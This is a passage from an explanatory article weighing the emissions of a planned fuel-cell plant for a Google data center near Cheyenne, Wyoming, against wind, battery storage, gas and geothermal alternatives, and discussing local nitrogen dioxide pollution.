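The Cheyenne deal is also part of a wider move toward gas by Google and other large technology companies. Cleanview found no visible role for gas power in Google's data center strategy before 2025. Since then, besides the Illinois deal, Google has partnered with Crusoe on a Texas campus where Crusoe plans a 933 MW gas plant without carbon capture. Google told Cleanview that it had not signed a contract for that plant's power. Alex Dewar of the consulting firm BCG told Axios that all the largest technology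 companies were pursuing gas without capture, however strict their climate goals.

### Would wind and storage do better?

Wyoming has some of the best wind in the country, but wind farms can't supply steady power by themselves. Mary Throne, general counsel of Prometheus, which is planning another data center in the state, told Wyoming Public Media that a 1,000 MW wind farm does not provide the same capacity as a gas or coal plant of that size. Her company has an interest in making this argument, but she is right.

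About 1,600 MW of wind turbines averaging 42 percent of full power could match the fuel cells' yearly output. Covering calm days would be harder. S&P Global reports that Google is buying power from a solar project in Arkansas that will eventually have 2.9 GWh of batteries. That much storage could replace the Cheyenne plant's average output of 667 MW for a little over four hours. Covering a two-day calm would take 32 GWh, 11 times as much.

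Google found a similar problem in 2023 when it modeled ways to reach 90 percent carbon-free energy at its data centers worldwide. With only wind, solar and four-hour batteries, it would need capacity of about three times its average load. Adding newer technologies, including clean firm power, cut both the cost and the capacity by about 40 percent.

But Google would not have to choose between wind alone and gas alone. Suppose wind supplied 60 percent of the power when the data center needed it, and a combined-cycle plant without capture supplied the rest. Counting methane leaks over 100 years:

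40% × 419 kg ≈ 168 kg per MWh

The fuel cells would have to capture about 80 percent of their CO₂ to be as clean as the mix of wind and gas. At 90 percent they would be somewhat cleaner, and at 60 percent clearly worse. The mix would need no CO₂ pipeline or storage wells, but Google would have to pay for both the wind farms and a full-sized backup plant. Someone would also have to build power lines with far more capacity than the planned 590 MW of grid service, and the long wait for large turbines would remain.

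Geothermal power can be both carbon-free and firm. JPT's *Fervo, Google Sign 396-MW Agreement* reports that Google will buy 396 MW of geothermal power from a Fervo Energy project in Utah that is due to come online in 2028. This does not show that Fervo could have built a similar plant near Cheyenne in time.

### Local air

The environmental case for the fuel cells is stronger on local air pollution, because that benefit does not depend on carbon capture. The fuel cells would emit very small amounts of nitrogen oxides, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Beyond the Smokestack* (2024) identifies as a key pollutant from gas plants because they cause and worsen respiratory diseases, especially asthma.

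The fuel cells avoid most of the nitrogen dioxide pollution that another 702 MW of turbines would add. This matters more here than at most sites, because the turbines Tallgrass is already building next door could by themselves bring short-term nitrogen dioxide levels almost to the legal limit. Adding more turbines might have required stricter controls or a different location. The fuel cells would not reduce the pollution from Tallgrass's turbines.
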